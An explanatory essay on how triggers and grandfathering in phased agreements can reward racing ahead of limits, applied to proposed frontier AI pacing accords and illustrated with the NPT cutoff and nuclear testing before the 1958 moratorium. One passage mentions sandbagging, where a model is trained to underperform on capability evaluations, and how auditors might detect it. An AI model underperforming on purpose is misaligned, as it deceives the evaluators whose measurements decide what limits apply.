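# Grandfathering and the incentive to race ahead of limits in phased AI agreements

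## How phased agreements and their triggers create incentives

A phased agreement is an international accord whose obligations take effect in stages, or phases. A trigger moves the parties from one phase to the next, and it can be a date, an event or a measurement that crosses an agreed level. Negotiators in arms control, trade and environmental policy have used phased agreements for decades, partly because a government that would refuse a heavy obligation today will often accept a light one now and a heavy one later.

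Many proposals for international limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, proceed in phases, usually dialogue, then transparency, then verified limits. In the dialogue phase, governments compare concerns and set up channels for emergencies. In the transparency phase, governments or companies report large training runs, test results and accidents. The parties accept limits only in the last phase, with inspections or technical checks so that each side can confirm that the others are complying.

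Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a similar progression in September 2026. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought governments could most easily agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to a "speed limit" on AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves would be harder still. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for domestic American rules from a group that forecasts AI progress, instead starts with its bluntest measure, a temporary pause that would serve as a stopgap until regulators can run a more precise system.

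A trigger determines when a phase begins and, very often, who gets which treatment afterwards. If the trigger is a measurement, the level at which the rule starts to apply is called a threshold. If treatment depends on the past, the agreement needs a cutoff date to decide who or what counts as already existing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Grandfathering means exempting existing holders from a new rule or treating them better under it. A trigger can apply to each party separately, while a shared trigger binds everyone once any one party reaches the threshold. Triggers can also loosen a rule, which is why Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, includes what starts a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates among the things a credible pause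 must specify.

### What the trigger measures

Training compute, one of two quantities that come up repeatedly, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. Anyone with the right records can calculate it by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed the chips actually achieve, and the length of the run in seconds. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer knows the approximate figure before the run starts, so a limit can apply before the model exists.

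A compute threshold limits capability only indirectly, because compute is a proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold lets through more capable models each year.

The other possible trigger is measured capability. Evaluators test a model, and the rule applies if its results cross a set threshold. In *Coordinated Pausing*, an early scheme of this kind, failing an evaluation for dangerous capabilities triggers a pause. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% thought labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

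Capability is closer to what people care about, but it is harder to measure. A test must distinguish between models at the level where the rule begins, and tests stop doing this as models improve. Anthropic reports that METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, found that the model Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. That was near the limit of what METR could measure without writing new tasks. A company might also train its model to underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AI Futures Project expects that auditors could catch this, for example by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether its scores jump.

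The same group says compute and capability remain popular triggers despite all this because they are quantitative and outsiders can verify them. In principle, it would prefer to regulate the risk that each company's operations pose, but risk estimates are subjective, and companies would press the assessors for favourable ones. An imperfect measure of danger may therefore be a better trigger than a more accurate judgement that companies can influence.

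### Early rush, race to qualify and lock-in

A trigger can reward the conduct it is meant to restrain, and it can do so in three ways that people often conflate.

An early rush happens when people do something sooner than planned because they expect a limit on it. If fuel duty is due to rise on Monday, drivers fill their tanks on Sunday, though they may burn no more petrol over the year. With AI, moving the date can be harmful in itself, because a model that arrives six months early leaves six months less to test it and build defences.

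In a race to qualify, a party builds up an activity or capability because having it will earn a better status or a larger allowance. For example, a traveller two flights short of an airline's gold tier books a December trip they would not otherwise have taken. A similar incentive arises when later allowances depend on a baseline, the period whose recorded activity sets each party's share, because a party that does more during that period is allowed to do more afterwards.

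Lock-in occurs when a rule lastingly preserves the ranking that held when it took effect. If a city stops issuing taxi licences, for example, current holders keep theirs, and a better driver who arrives ten years later has to buy or rent one from them. Lock-in is a result rather than a kind of conduct, and it can happen to parties who didn't expect it. Anticipating it gives them a reason to be ahead when the rule takes effect.

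A single hypothetical treaty could contain all of these. Suppose governments announce in January that, from July, no one may train a model using more than a certain amount of compute. Any country that already has such a model by then gets a permanent seat on the inspecting council, and each country's share of computing capacity stays fixed at its July level. In the spring, companies rush to start training runs they had planned for the autumn. A country with little use for a giant model trains one anyway to get the seat. The July ranking remains in place twenty years later, regardless of how the countries have changed.

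Each effect responds to a different change in the agreement's text. The early rush depends on when the limit starts, so a cutoff date in the previous December would remove most of the reason to hurry. The seat would still be just as valuable to a country that expects a second round of admissions. Countries race for the seat because reaching the threshold earns them one, so abolishing it would end that race, but companies would still hurry to beat July. Lock-in depends on what happens after the freeze, so reopening the shares every few years would weaken it even if the opening shares were unfair.

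### Why conduct changes before a trigger fires

These incentives depend on expectations. Drivers who expect fuel to cost more on Monday fill their tanks beforehand, even if the government then cancels the increase.

A little arithmetic shows how weak the belief can be. Suppose a company plans a training run for next year that is worth V to it. It puts the probability of a ban by then at p, and the probability that a ban would spare models already trained at g. Doing the run now costs an extra c, in dearer chips or skipped checks. Hurrying gains the company something only if the ban comes and existing models are exempt, so it pays to hurry when

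p × g × V > c.

If V is 100 and c is 10, a 30% chance of a ban and an even chance of an exemption are enough for the company to bring the run forward, because 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15, which is more than c. It does so even though it thinks the ban will probably never happen. If it is sure there will be no exemption, g is zero and it no longer has this reason to hurry.

A race to qualify follows the same logic, except that V is now the value of the better status and c is the cost of reaching the threshold. Lock-in raises that value by making the status last longer. A privilege worth 5 a year is worth 10 if the parties expect to renegotiate in two years and 100 if they expect it to last for twenty (ignoring discounting). The longer a ranking is expected to last, the more it is worth spending beforehand to improve one's place in it.

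Expecting a limit can also slow an activity down. A data centre that takes three years to build is a poor investment if a cap will leave it idle in year two. Whether talk of limits speeds up or slows down an activity therefore depends largely on whether people expect the rule to exempt what already exists.

Thresholds based on measurements rather than dates can also create an incentive to race, because parties can forecast when someone will reach them. In June 2026 Anthropic estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can reliably complete was doubling roughly every four months, with its model Claude Opus 4.6 managing 12-hour tasks. At that rate, a treaty threshold of 48-hour tasks would have been two doublings, or about eight months, beyond that model.

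Each party also has to guess what the others will do. The leader, the party with the most capable AI at the time, may hurry because it thinks the follower, the next party behind it, is hurrying. Negotiators sometimes try to prevent this with a standstill, a promise not to expand the activity while parties negotiate or ratify the limits. But a standstill is itself a limit, so parties can anticipate it and hurry before it begins.

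### The calls for pacing in 2026 and the talks between Washington and Beijing

Until recently, most of this concerned only theorists, but during 2026 frontier AI companies began asking for the means to slow down. Anthropic wrote in June that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, and that it expected to do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a verifiable way. Such a pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. The company acknowledged that developers would be tempted to cheat, because one that carried on while the others paused could take the lead.

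On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI backed the statement as a company, saying that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). Such a request amounts to a call for a trigger without specifying its level.

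The signatories also acknowledged that no lab could realistically step back alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likened this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone held back.

On Saturday 12 September, the heads of rival labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Amodei published an essay in the morning, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed by early afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind added his support in the evening (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, the calls were a bid for rules that suit the incumbents.

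In his essay, Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China; beyond that, Chinese projects that have not slowed would overtake them. Because a larger lead would let its companies slow down more, a government that accepts this argument has a motive to widen its lead before any limit is triggered, even if no treaty rewards being ahead. Earlier that week, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been blunter, saying that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

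The U.S. and China had nevertheless just held their first AI dialogue, even as President Trump rejected guardrails in public, Roytburg (2026) reported on 24 September in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. At a summit in Washington that week, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents but made no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

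Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He also said that American labs needed to keep their technological lead. That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work. The two leaders could next meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which Trump says Xi will attend, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

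No phased international limit on frontier AI is in force as of 5 December 2026. The United States and China have begun dialogue, usually the first phase, but have announced neither a ceiling on training nor a trigger for one. Evidence about how parties behave around triggers therefore has to come largely from other fields: nuclear weapons, nuclear tests, warships and pollution. These comparisons are imperfect because training runs, as Anthropic points out, are far easier to hide than missile silos, and they use general-purpose equipment. Past verification regimes, such as the one for the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, took decades to build. Rival navies could count each other's ships under construction, and a battleship took years to finish. A rush to train models before an AI limit took effect could be over in months, and the buildings would look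 no different from outside.

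## The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cutoff

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is probably the best-known case of grandfathering in international law. It opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. The treaty divides its members into two classes based on a cutoff date. Article IX(3), as given in *Text of the Treaty* from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify, listed here with the years of their first explosions: the United States (1945), the Soviet Union (1949), the United Kingdom (1952), France (1960) and China (1964). Russia has since taken the Soviet Union's place. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since the cutoff.

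The rule requires an explosion as well as a weapon, so a country with finished but untested bombs doesn't qualify. Shaker (2016), in a history of the negotiations, points to a rival criterion, the national decision to make or otherwise possess a bomb, which D. G. Brennan of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, discussed in April 1967. A decision is closer to what worries neighbouring countries, but governments make such decisions in secret and outsiders can't date them, whereas a test is hard to hide. A country that had secretly exploded a device before the cutoff could in theory have revealed it later and claimed the status, but none has.

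The rule also classifies countries only by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before the cutoff. During the talks, Sweden's delegate, Alva Myrdal, distinguished the nuclear superpowers, other countries with some nuclear weapons, countries that could build them, and countries that clearly could not, and she wondered whether one treaty could cover them all. The treaty has only two classes, with no separate class for countries that acquire the bomb after the cutoff.

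### When the date entered the text

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the NPT mainly in Geneva, where they co-chaired the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee. Each submitted a draft in 1965, and then they argued for a year over whether NATO could share control of nuclear weapons with West Germany. They began private talks in the autumn of 1966. By the end of that year, according to the State Department's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, they had tentatively agreed on the basic bans on transferring and acquiring weapons. On 24 August 1967 they gave the committee separate but identical texts.

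Those texts included the cutoff. The State Department's *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967), sent to American embassies with the full draft attached, has the definition in Article VI, with the same date and almost exactly the same words as the final treaty. *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999), a history by the former Soviet diplomat Timerbaev, dates the proposal to the August draft and reports that the definition reached the final treaty unchanged. The co-chairmen's revised draft of 18 January 1968 changed the amendment rules and turned a preamble line about regional nuclear-free zones into an article, but did not change the definition.

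When the rest of the world first read the rule, then, the date was already almost eight months in the past.

Washington and Moscow had been working from a private draft dated 7 June 1967. The State Department's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, a declassified internal history, describes the changes Moscow wanted before it approved that draft in August. The definition of a nuclear-weapon state, which contains the cutoff date, isn't among them, which suggests that the date was already in the June draft. But by June it was too late for any other state to test a bomb before the cutoff. If the co-chairmen had picked the date during their talks in late 1966, the people who knew worked for two governments that had tested bombs long before and had no need to beat the cutoff.

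The United States explained the date by pointing to Resolution 2149, which the UN General Assembly adopted late in 1966. The resolution urged all states to avoid any action that might help nuclear weapons spread while the treaty was pending. The cutoff ensured that a country that ignored this appeal for a standstill would not gain nuclear-weapon-state status by doing so, although nothing in the American account suggests that the resolution included a warning of this consequence.

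Backdating the cutoff did not change which countries qualified as nuclear-weapon states. No country carried out a first nuclear test between October 1964 and May 1974, so any cutoff in that period would have produced the same five. But the early date did remove an incentive to race. If the August 1967 draft had set the cutoff at 1 January 1970, a government close to a bomb would have had more than two years' notice that a single explosion would exempt it from the treaty's central prohibition. Because the date had already passed, no government could gain that exemption by testing quickly. The NPT is therefore a very clear example of lock-in but a poor example of a rush caused by a known deadline.

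### Whether the prospect of a treaty hurried anyone

A weaker claim could still be true. Governments might have hurried because they expected some treaty, even without knowing its date.

Governments had plenty of warning. Western governments first proposed a non-proliferation commitment in August 1957, as part of a larger disarmament package. In 1961 the General Assembly unanimously approved an Irish resolution calling for an agreement under which nuclear states would not hand over their weapons and states without them would not make any. President Johnson publicly proposed such an agreement in January 1964. By July 1965 American intelligence analysts were assessing how other governments would respond to a joint US-Soviet draft, in a paper for the Secretary of State titled *Attitudes of Selected Countries on Accession to a US-Soviet Co-sponsored Draft Agreement* (Hughes, 1965).

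The Irish resolution also strongly suggested that existing nuclear powers would be grandfathered. Only states "not possessing" nuclear weapons would promise not to make them, so a country that had the bomb on signing day could expect to keep it. In terms of the previous section's inequality, the chances of a limit and of an exemption both looked substantial. If expectations alone were enough to start a rush, there should have been one between 1961 and 1967.

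China is the only country that first tested in those years, and its conduct doesn't fit well with a race for favoured status. Its leaders had decided to build a bomb in 1955, two years before the first Western proposal. By September 1963, according to the State Department history, Beijing had made clear that it would not join any non-proliferation agreement. When the August 1967 draft gave China the favoured status, Beijing called the draft a "hoax", and it stayed out of the treaty until 1992. A government racing for that status would presumably have claimed it sooner. China may still have wanted a working bomb before other countries found a way to stop it, but it had reason to fear such interference with or without a treaty.

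Israel is a harder case. By later accounts from participants, it assembled its first crude devices in the days around the war of June 1967, after the cutoff but before anyone outside the negotiations had seen the rule. The war explains this timing better than the treaty does, because Israel's leaders feared for the country's survival, although the private American-Soviet draft is dated in the middle of the war. Assembling a device would not have earned Israel nuclear-weapon status anyway, since that required an explosion, and Israel has never declared one. It has preferred to leave its arsenal unacknowledged. The backdated cutoff gave it no reason to change that policy, whereas a future cutoff would have offered it nuclear-weapon status in return for a test.

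India had the best reasons to hurry. It had fought a border war with China in 1962, and China tested a nuclear weapon two years later. Throughout the negotiations, India asked for a credible guarantee against nuclear attack. In 1964 American officials already listed India, Israel and Sweden as countries that might start making nuclear weapons. At Geneva, India also refused to give up the right to nuclear explosives for civil engineering. The Indian delegate compared its position to that of Switzerland, which made no cars but would not sign away the right to make them.

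India did not test until 18 May 1974, more than seven years after the cutoff and four years after the treaty took effect. It called the explosion peaceful, but that would have made no difference, because the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state covers any nuclear explosive device, and the drafters had concluded that nobody could tell a civil explosive from a bomb. The test did not make India a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. Adrian Fisher, the deputy director of the US arms control agency, had told senators in advance that the definition would exclude any nation that acquired the bomb after the cutoff. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* explains that India, Israel and Pakistan could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states. They would have to give up their weapons to do so.

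South Africa built a handful of nuclear devices in the 1970s and 1980s, never exploded one, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Its programme came too late to have been an attempt to meet the 1967 cutoff. If the treaty had given nuclear-weapon status to any country that had tested a device before joining, South Africa would have had a reason to test one first.

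Other capable countries responded to the coming treaty by bargaining and delaying. Italy and West Germany pressed for a limited term. Switzerland asked the co-chairmen to confirm that enriching uranium and extracting plutonium for civil purposes would remain legal, and the United States agreed that enrichment under inspection would not in itself break the rules. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, Australian atomic energy officials were confident that they could build a weapon "on short notice", and the prime minister objected to giving up that option for as long as 25 years. These governments wanted to remain close to being able to build a bomb, but none of them tested one to get in ahead of the treaty.

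Countries probably didn't rush to build bombs before the cutoff partly because building one takes years and most of its value lies in the bomb itself, with legal status adding only a little. Reluctant countries could also simply refuse to sign the NPT. Because a treaty binds only the states that join it, a government willing to stay outside had little reason to fear the limit. A company facing a national law on training runs cannot opt out without moving abroad, so the absence of a nuclear rush in the 1960s is only weak evidence that AI firms wouldn't rush to get ahead of such a law.

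First tests are also limited evidence, because they don't reveal laboratory research that never led to an explosion. The prospect of a treaty may have sped up such research.

### What the status confers

Article II of the treaty forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear explosives. No article imposes the same ban on the five nuclear-weapon states, so they may build more and better bombs, although the treaty does not grant them a right to keep nuclear weapons.

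The five nuclear-weapon states also have some smaller privileges. Article III obliges only the non-nuclear members to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Industrial countries worried that this would put them at a commercial disadvantage, so in December 1967 the United States offered to open its own nuclear facilities, except those with direct national security significance. The other four later voluntarily accepted some inspections too. The five may also help one another design weapons, though they may not hand over finished ones. Shaker notes that the negotiators wanted to protect existing American cooperation with Britain. India objected that such help would let an advanced nuclear power improve the arsenal of a backward one.

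Countries can no longer earn nuclear-weapon status under the treaty, but a successor state can inherit it. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Senate that a future federal European state could succeed to the nuclear status of one of its members. Russia later inherited the Soviet Union's status, while Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had Soviet warheads on their territory, joined as non-nuclear-weapon states.

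The same five countries hold the permanent seats on the UN Security Council, but they didn't get those seats from the treaty or by having the bomb. The UN Charter assigned the seats in June 1945, about three weeks before the first nuclear test.

### What the five owe in return

Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear states make them. They give up little by promising this, since each benefits from having fewer nuclear rivals.

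Article VI was meant to be the main obligation balancing the exemption of the five nuclear-weapon states. It commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. The *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection* from NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, presents it this way.

The treaty's disarmament article does little to offset the advantage that the cutoff gives the nuclear-weapon states, and its drafting history shows why. The August 1967 draft had no disarmament article, only a declaration of intent in the preamble. India had wanted the treaty to begin with a universal ban on producing nuclear weapons. In September 1967 Mexico proposed an article under which the nuclear-weapon states in particular would negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" towards aims that included a ban on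 nuclear tests. The final article binds all parties alike and omits both Mexico's phrase and the test ban. It sets no number of warheads, no deadline and no consequence for failure.

If one reads the NPT as a phased agreement, with non-proliferation first and disarmament second, nothing in it triggers the second phase. The non-nuclear members took on a precise duty immediately, and inspectors check their compliance. The nuclear members accepted a duty to negotiate, which they can claim to be meeting as long as talks are under way or might resume. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that the obligation includes bringing the negotiations to a conclusion, but an advisory opinion cannot compel them to do so. Timerbaev credited the United States and Russia with real reductions by 1999 and observed that Britain, France and China had yet to begin negotiating.

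### Why the list is so hard to change

The definition is part of the treaty, so adding a country would require an amendment under Article VIII. Any party may propose one, and a third of the parties can require a conference. Approval then requires a majority of all the parties, which is 96 votes with about 190 members.

The majority must also include all five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty and every party that sat on the IAEA's 35-seat Board of Governors when the amendment was circulated. Any one of these states can therefore block an amendment. Even an approved amendment applies only to the parties that ratify it.

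India would need an amendment to get onto the list, but it can't propose one because it isn't a party. It could join first, but it would then have to stop making nuclear weapons. If another country sponsored the change, China could veto it to deny India that status, and a non-nuclear country on the board could veto it to avoid rewarding a latecomer.

The co-chairmen made the procedure this difficult on purpose. According to Timerbaev, they regarded it as essential to the strength of the treaty, and several non-nuclear countries objected. In December 1966 the Soviet side had even proposed that review conferences should aim not to weaken the parties' obligations. For the goal of stopping the spread of the bomb, the negotiators may well have been right, since a list that countries could join by majority vote would have invited a race to qualify. The same clause creates the lock-in and protects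 against racing, so loosening the lock-in would have weakened that protection.

### The charge of discrimination and the reply to it

Indian officials have called the result "nuclear apartheid", and milder critics speak of nuclear "haves" and "have-nots". The treaty permanently divides countries by whether they had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, regardless of their size, the threats they face or how responsibly they have behaved, so a country that first tested in 1964 keeps a privilege that one that first tested in 1974 can never obtain.

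India's original argument concerned the cause of proliferation as well as rank. Its delegate, V. C. Trivedi, argued that nuclear weapons spread to new countries because the countries that already had them were accumulating more. On this view, a treaty that restrained only newcomers would treat the symptom. India also appealed to a principle the General Assembly had adopted in 1965, that the treaty should leave no loophole for either nuclear or non-nuclear states to proliferate. Brazil agreed, and Sweden was sympathetic but more willing to compromise.

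The United States and the Soviet Union answered that agreements to limit the existing arsenals would take years, and that the number of nuclear countries might grow in the meantime. They did not really dispute that the arsenals were a problem.

Defenders of the treaty now usually argue that it limited the spread of nuclear weapons, even though it was unequal. *Aims, Limitations and Achievements*, an essay in New Left Review, assumes that the world would be less secure if most countries had nuclear weapons than if only a few did. Each non-nuclear member promised not to acquire them, but it also received the same promise from its neighbours, which for many countries were the more immediate danger. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued instead that nuclear weapons make their owners more careful, and so make war between them less likely. The essay responds that even if Waltz is right,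 the horror of a nuclear war would outweigh the lower likelihood of war.

Nuclear weapons have spread less than was feared in the 1960s, which supports the treaty's defenders. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it now. *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), a law journal article, lists 23 non-nuclear countries, named in Senate hearings, that looked capable of building nuclear weapons sooner or later. Only four of them, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, are known or believed to have done so. North Korea, which wasn't among the 23, joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and then tested a nuclear weapon.

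It is uncertain how much of this the treaty caused. Bombs were expensive, and the United States protected its allies and put heavy pressure on several governments that were tempted to build them. The treaty very likely had some effect, probably by giving each country some assurance about the others and giving inspectors a right to look. Still, it's hard to believe that Italy or Canada would have built a bomb if the treaty had failed.

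In any case, the reply doesn't refute the objection, because a rule can be unfair and still prevent wars. The unfairness could undermine the treaty by making countries less willing to comply, but so far it mostly hasn't. When the General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968, only four states voted against it and 21 abstained, including India, Brazil and France. France joined in 1992 and Brazil in 1998. Apart from the nuclear-armed countries outside the treaty, only South Sudan has not joined. Resentment has, however, made it harder for members to agree on anything further.

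### Renewal, exceptions and deadlock

For its first 25 years, the treaty's undecided duration gave states without nuclear weapons their one real source of leverage. In 1966 Fisher had suggested a term of five or ten years, partly to avoid the impression that countries were renouncing nuclear weapons forever. The two co-chairmen wanted the treaty to last indefinitely. As a compromise, Article X called for a conference after 25 years, where a majority would choose between extending the treaty indefinitely and extending it for one or more fixed periods.

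That conference met in New York in 1995 and on 11 May chose to extend the treaty indefinitely. A series of fixed periods would have allowed the non-nuclear majority to demand progress on disarmament before each renewal. The State Department describes the extension as unconditional, and legally it was, although Timerbaev stresses that the nuclear powers first had to reaffirm their commitment to eliminating their arsenals. The majority gave up that leverage in return for a promise much like the one it already had. The indefinite term also made the five nuclear powers' status more valuable to them.

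Because the list could not change, governments worked around it. After India's 1974 test, a group of countries that export nuclear technology began to coordinate their rules, and they later agreed to sell only to countries that put all their nuclear facilities under inspection. In 2008, ten years after India tested again, the group exempted it from that requirement in exchange for commitments that included inspections at its civil reactors and a continued halt to testing. India kept its weapons and gained access to fuel and reactors, which was much of what it had lost by being excluded. Its status under the NPT did not change. The exemption made lock-in less damaging for one large country that had stayed outside the treaty, and it gave members that had renounced the bomb reason to question what they had gained by doing so.

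Non-nuclear governments also tried to replace the two classes with one. In 2017, 122 of them voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for every party. No country with nuclear weapons has joined, and a treaty cannot bind countries outside it. The new treaty has therefore mostly added a second promise to forgo nuclear weapons from countries that had already made one. By joining, they also state publicly that they no longer accept the exemption of the five.

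The NPT's review conferences, held roughly every five years, are the remaining forum where the non-nuclear members can press the five nuclear-weapon states directly. The latest ended in May 2026 without agreement. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, reports that it deadlocked over Iran, much as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had over other regional disputes. Six months later, according to Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, members remained divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The conferences proceed by consensus, and when one fails, the treaty continues unchanged. The five therefore keep their status without having to persuade the other members, while the countries that want disarmament leave without a new commitment to hold them to.

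## Rushing before a limit takes effect

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff was backdated, so nobody could rush to beat it, but other limits were announced months or years before they took effect. Records of nuclear tests, tree felling and coal deliveries show that people used that time in very different ways.

The argument that advance notice of a limit causes a rush assumes that people foresee the limit, that acting early gives them some chance of escaping it, and that escaping it is worth more to them than what they lose by rushing.

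### A worked example

Suppose a developer plans to finish a training run in month 18, and the run is worth 100 to it. A limit that would forbid the run takes effect in month 12. The developer can finish sooner, but each additional month saved costs more than the one before, because the developer has to outbid other buyers for chips and take engineers off other work. If finishing m months early costs 0.5 × m², finishing six months early to beat the limit costs 0.5 × 36 = 18.

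The developer gets nothing if it waits. If it rushes, it pays 18 and gets the 100 only if the rule exempts existing models, so it rushes if it thinks the chance of an exemption is above 18%. This is the inequality from the first section when the limit is certain to arrive. If the limit has only an even chance of arriving, the chance of an exemption must be above 36%, because half the time the developer could have trained the model in month 18 anyway.

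The date on which the exemption ends makes a large difference:

| Exemption covers runs finished by | Months of haste | Cost of haste | Chance of exemption needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | 15 | 112.5 | Never worthwhile |
| Month 6 | 12 | 72 | 72% |
| Month 9 | 9 | 40.5 | 40.5% |
| Month 12 | 6 | 18 | 18% |
| Month 15 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5% |

Backdating moves the developer up the table, because the limit still starts in month 12 but only runs finished by an earlier cutoff date are exempt. If that date falls before the announcement, as the 1967 cutoff did, the developer has no reason to hurry. A slightly later cutoff would also work if it came before about month 4, because rushing would cost more than the run is worth. The developer would then wait even if it were sure of an exemption.

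A longer notice period puts the developer in a lower row of the table. If the limit starts in month 15, a 5% chance of exemption is enough to justify hurrying. If it starts in month 18, the developer no longer needs to hurry this run, but it now faces the same choice about a run planned for month 24. Longer notice also gives developers more time to find the chips and staff they would need to hurry.

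Doubt about the exemption deters rushing only if developers think an exemption is unlikely enough. If a government stays silent, developers may guess that the chance is 30%, and they will still rush. The chance needed to make rushing worthwhile also falls as the value of the run rises. If the run were worth 1,000 and haste still cost 18, a 1.8% chance would be enough. For the most valuable models, vagueness is therefore a weak deterrent compared with a credible statement that there will be no exemption.

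The example so far assumes that the developer bears the whole cost of rushing. But it might save the six months partly by skipping safety tests, and other people would bear much of that risk. Suppose the skipped tests impose an expected harm of 40 on them. With an even chance of exemption, the developer expects to gain 50 − 18 = 32, so it rushes, although the total for everyone is a loss of 8. Rushing is worthwhile overall only if the chance of exemption exceeds 58%, but the developer expects to gain from it whenever the chance exceeds 18%. Even this calculation overstates the case for rushing, because it counts the full 100 as a benefit to the world, and the governments presumably imposed the limit because they thought such runs did harm.

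### Nuclear tests before three deadlines

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva. The United States carried out 32 tests in 1957, 77 in 1958, and none in 1959 or 1960, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015). It carried out more tests in 1958 than in the previous three years combined.

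Taken alone, these figures exaggerate the rush. Nearly half of the 1958 tests belonged to Hardtack I, a series in the Pacific run by the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. The Commission planned the series in January, well before there was a deadline, and began it in April. Its planners may already have had a ban in mind, since the Soviet Union proposed a joint moratorium early that year and, as the National Security Archive recounts, stopped its own tests at the end of March.

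In late August 1958, the Commission's chairman, John McCone, told Eisenhower that officials had reviewed which tests they could fire by 31 October because they expected a suspension (McCone, 1958, *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission*). They now wanted nine nuclear detonations in Nevada that autumn, six of which they had already planned. They also wanted up to seven safety tests, which check that a bomb will not produce a nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive goes off by accident. Safety tests had been in the plans since January, so at this point the deadline had added three detonations. Officials had also dropped a large missile-warhead test that the Pentagon wanted.

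The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* (1997), an online history, lists 37 tests in Nevada between 12 September and 30 October, 21 more than McCone's August plan allowed for. Of these, 29 took place in October, including four on the last day. The history classifies 18 as safety tests and 19 as weapons development tests.

Many of the extra tests were repeats. One new design failed its safety test on 12 September, and similar devices failed on 17 September, 21 September and 5 October. With no deadline, the engineers might have spent the winter redesigning it. The history attributes the burst of testing partly to the coming moratorium and partly to the momentum of the arms race. The deadline caused three tests if we count only those that McCone's review added, or 24 if we count all those beyond the earlier plans. The true number is probably in between, which would still be a substantial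 rush for two months.

The Soviet Union behaved similarly. It resumed testing at the end of September 1958, continued until 3 November, and finished the year with 34 tests, up from 16 in 1957.

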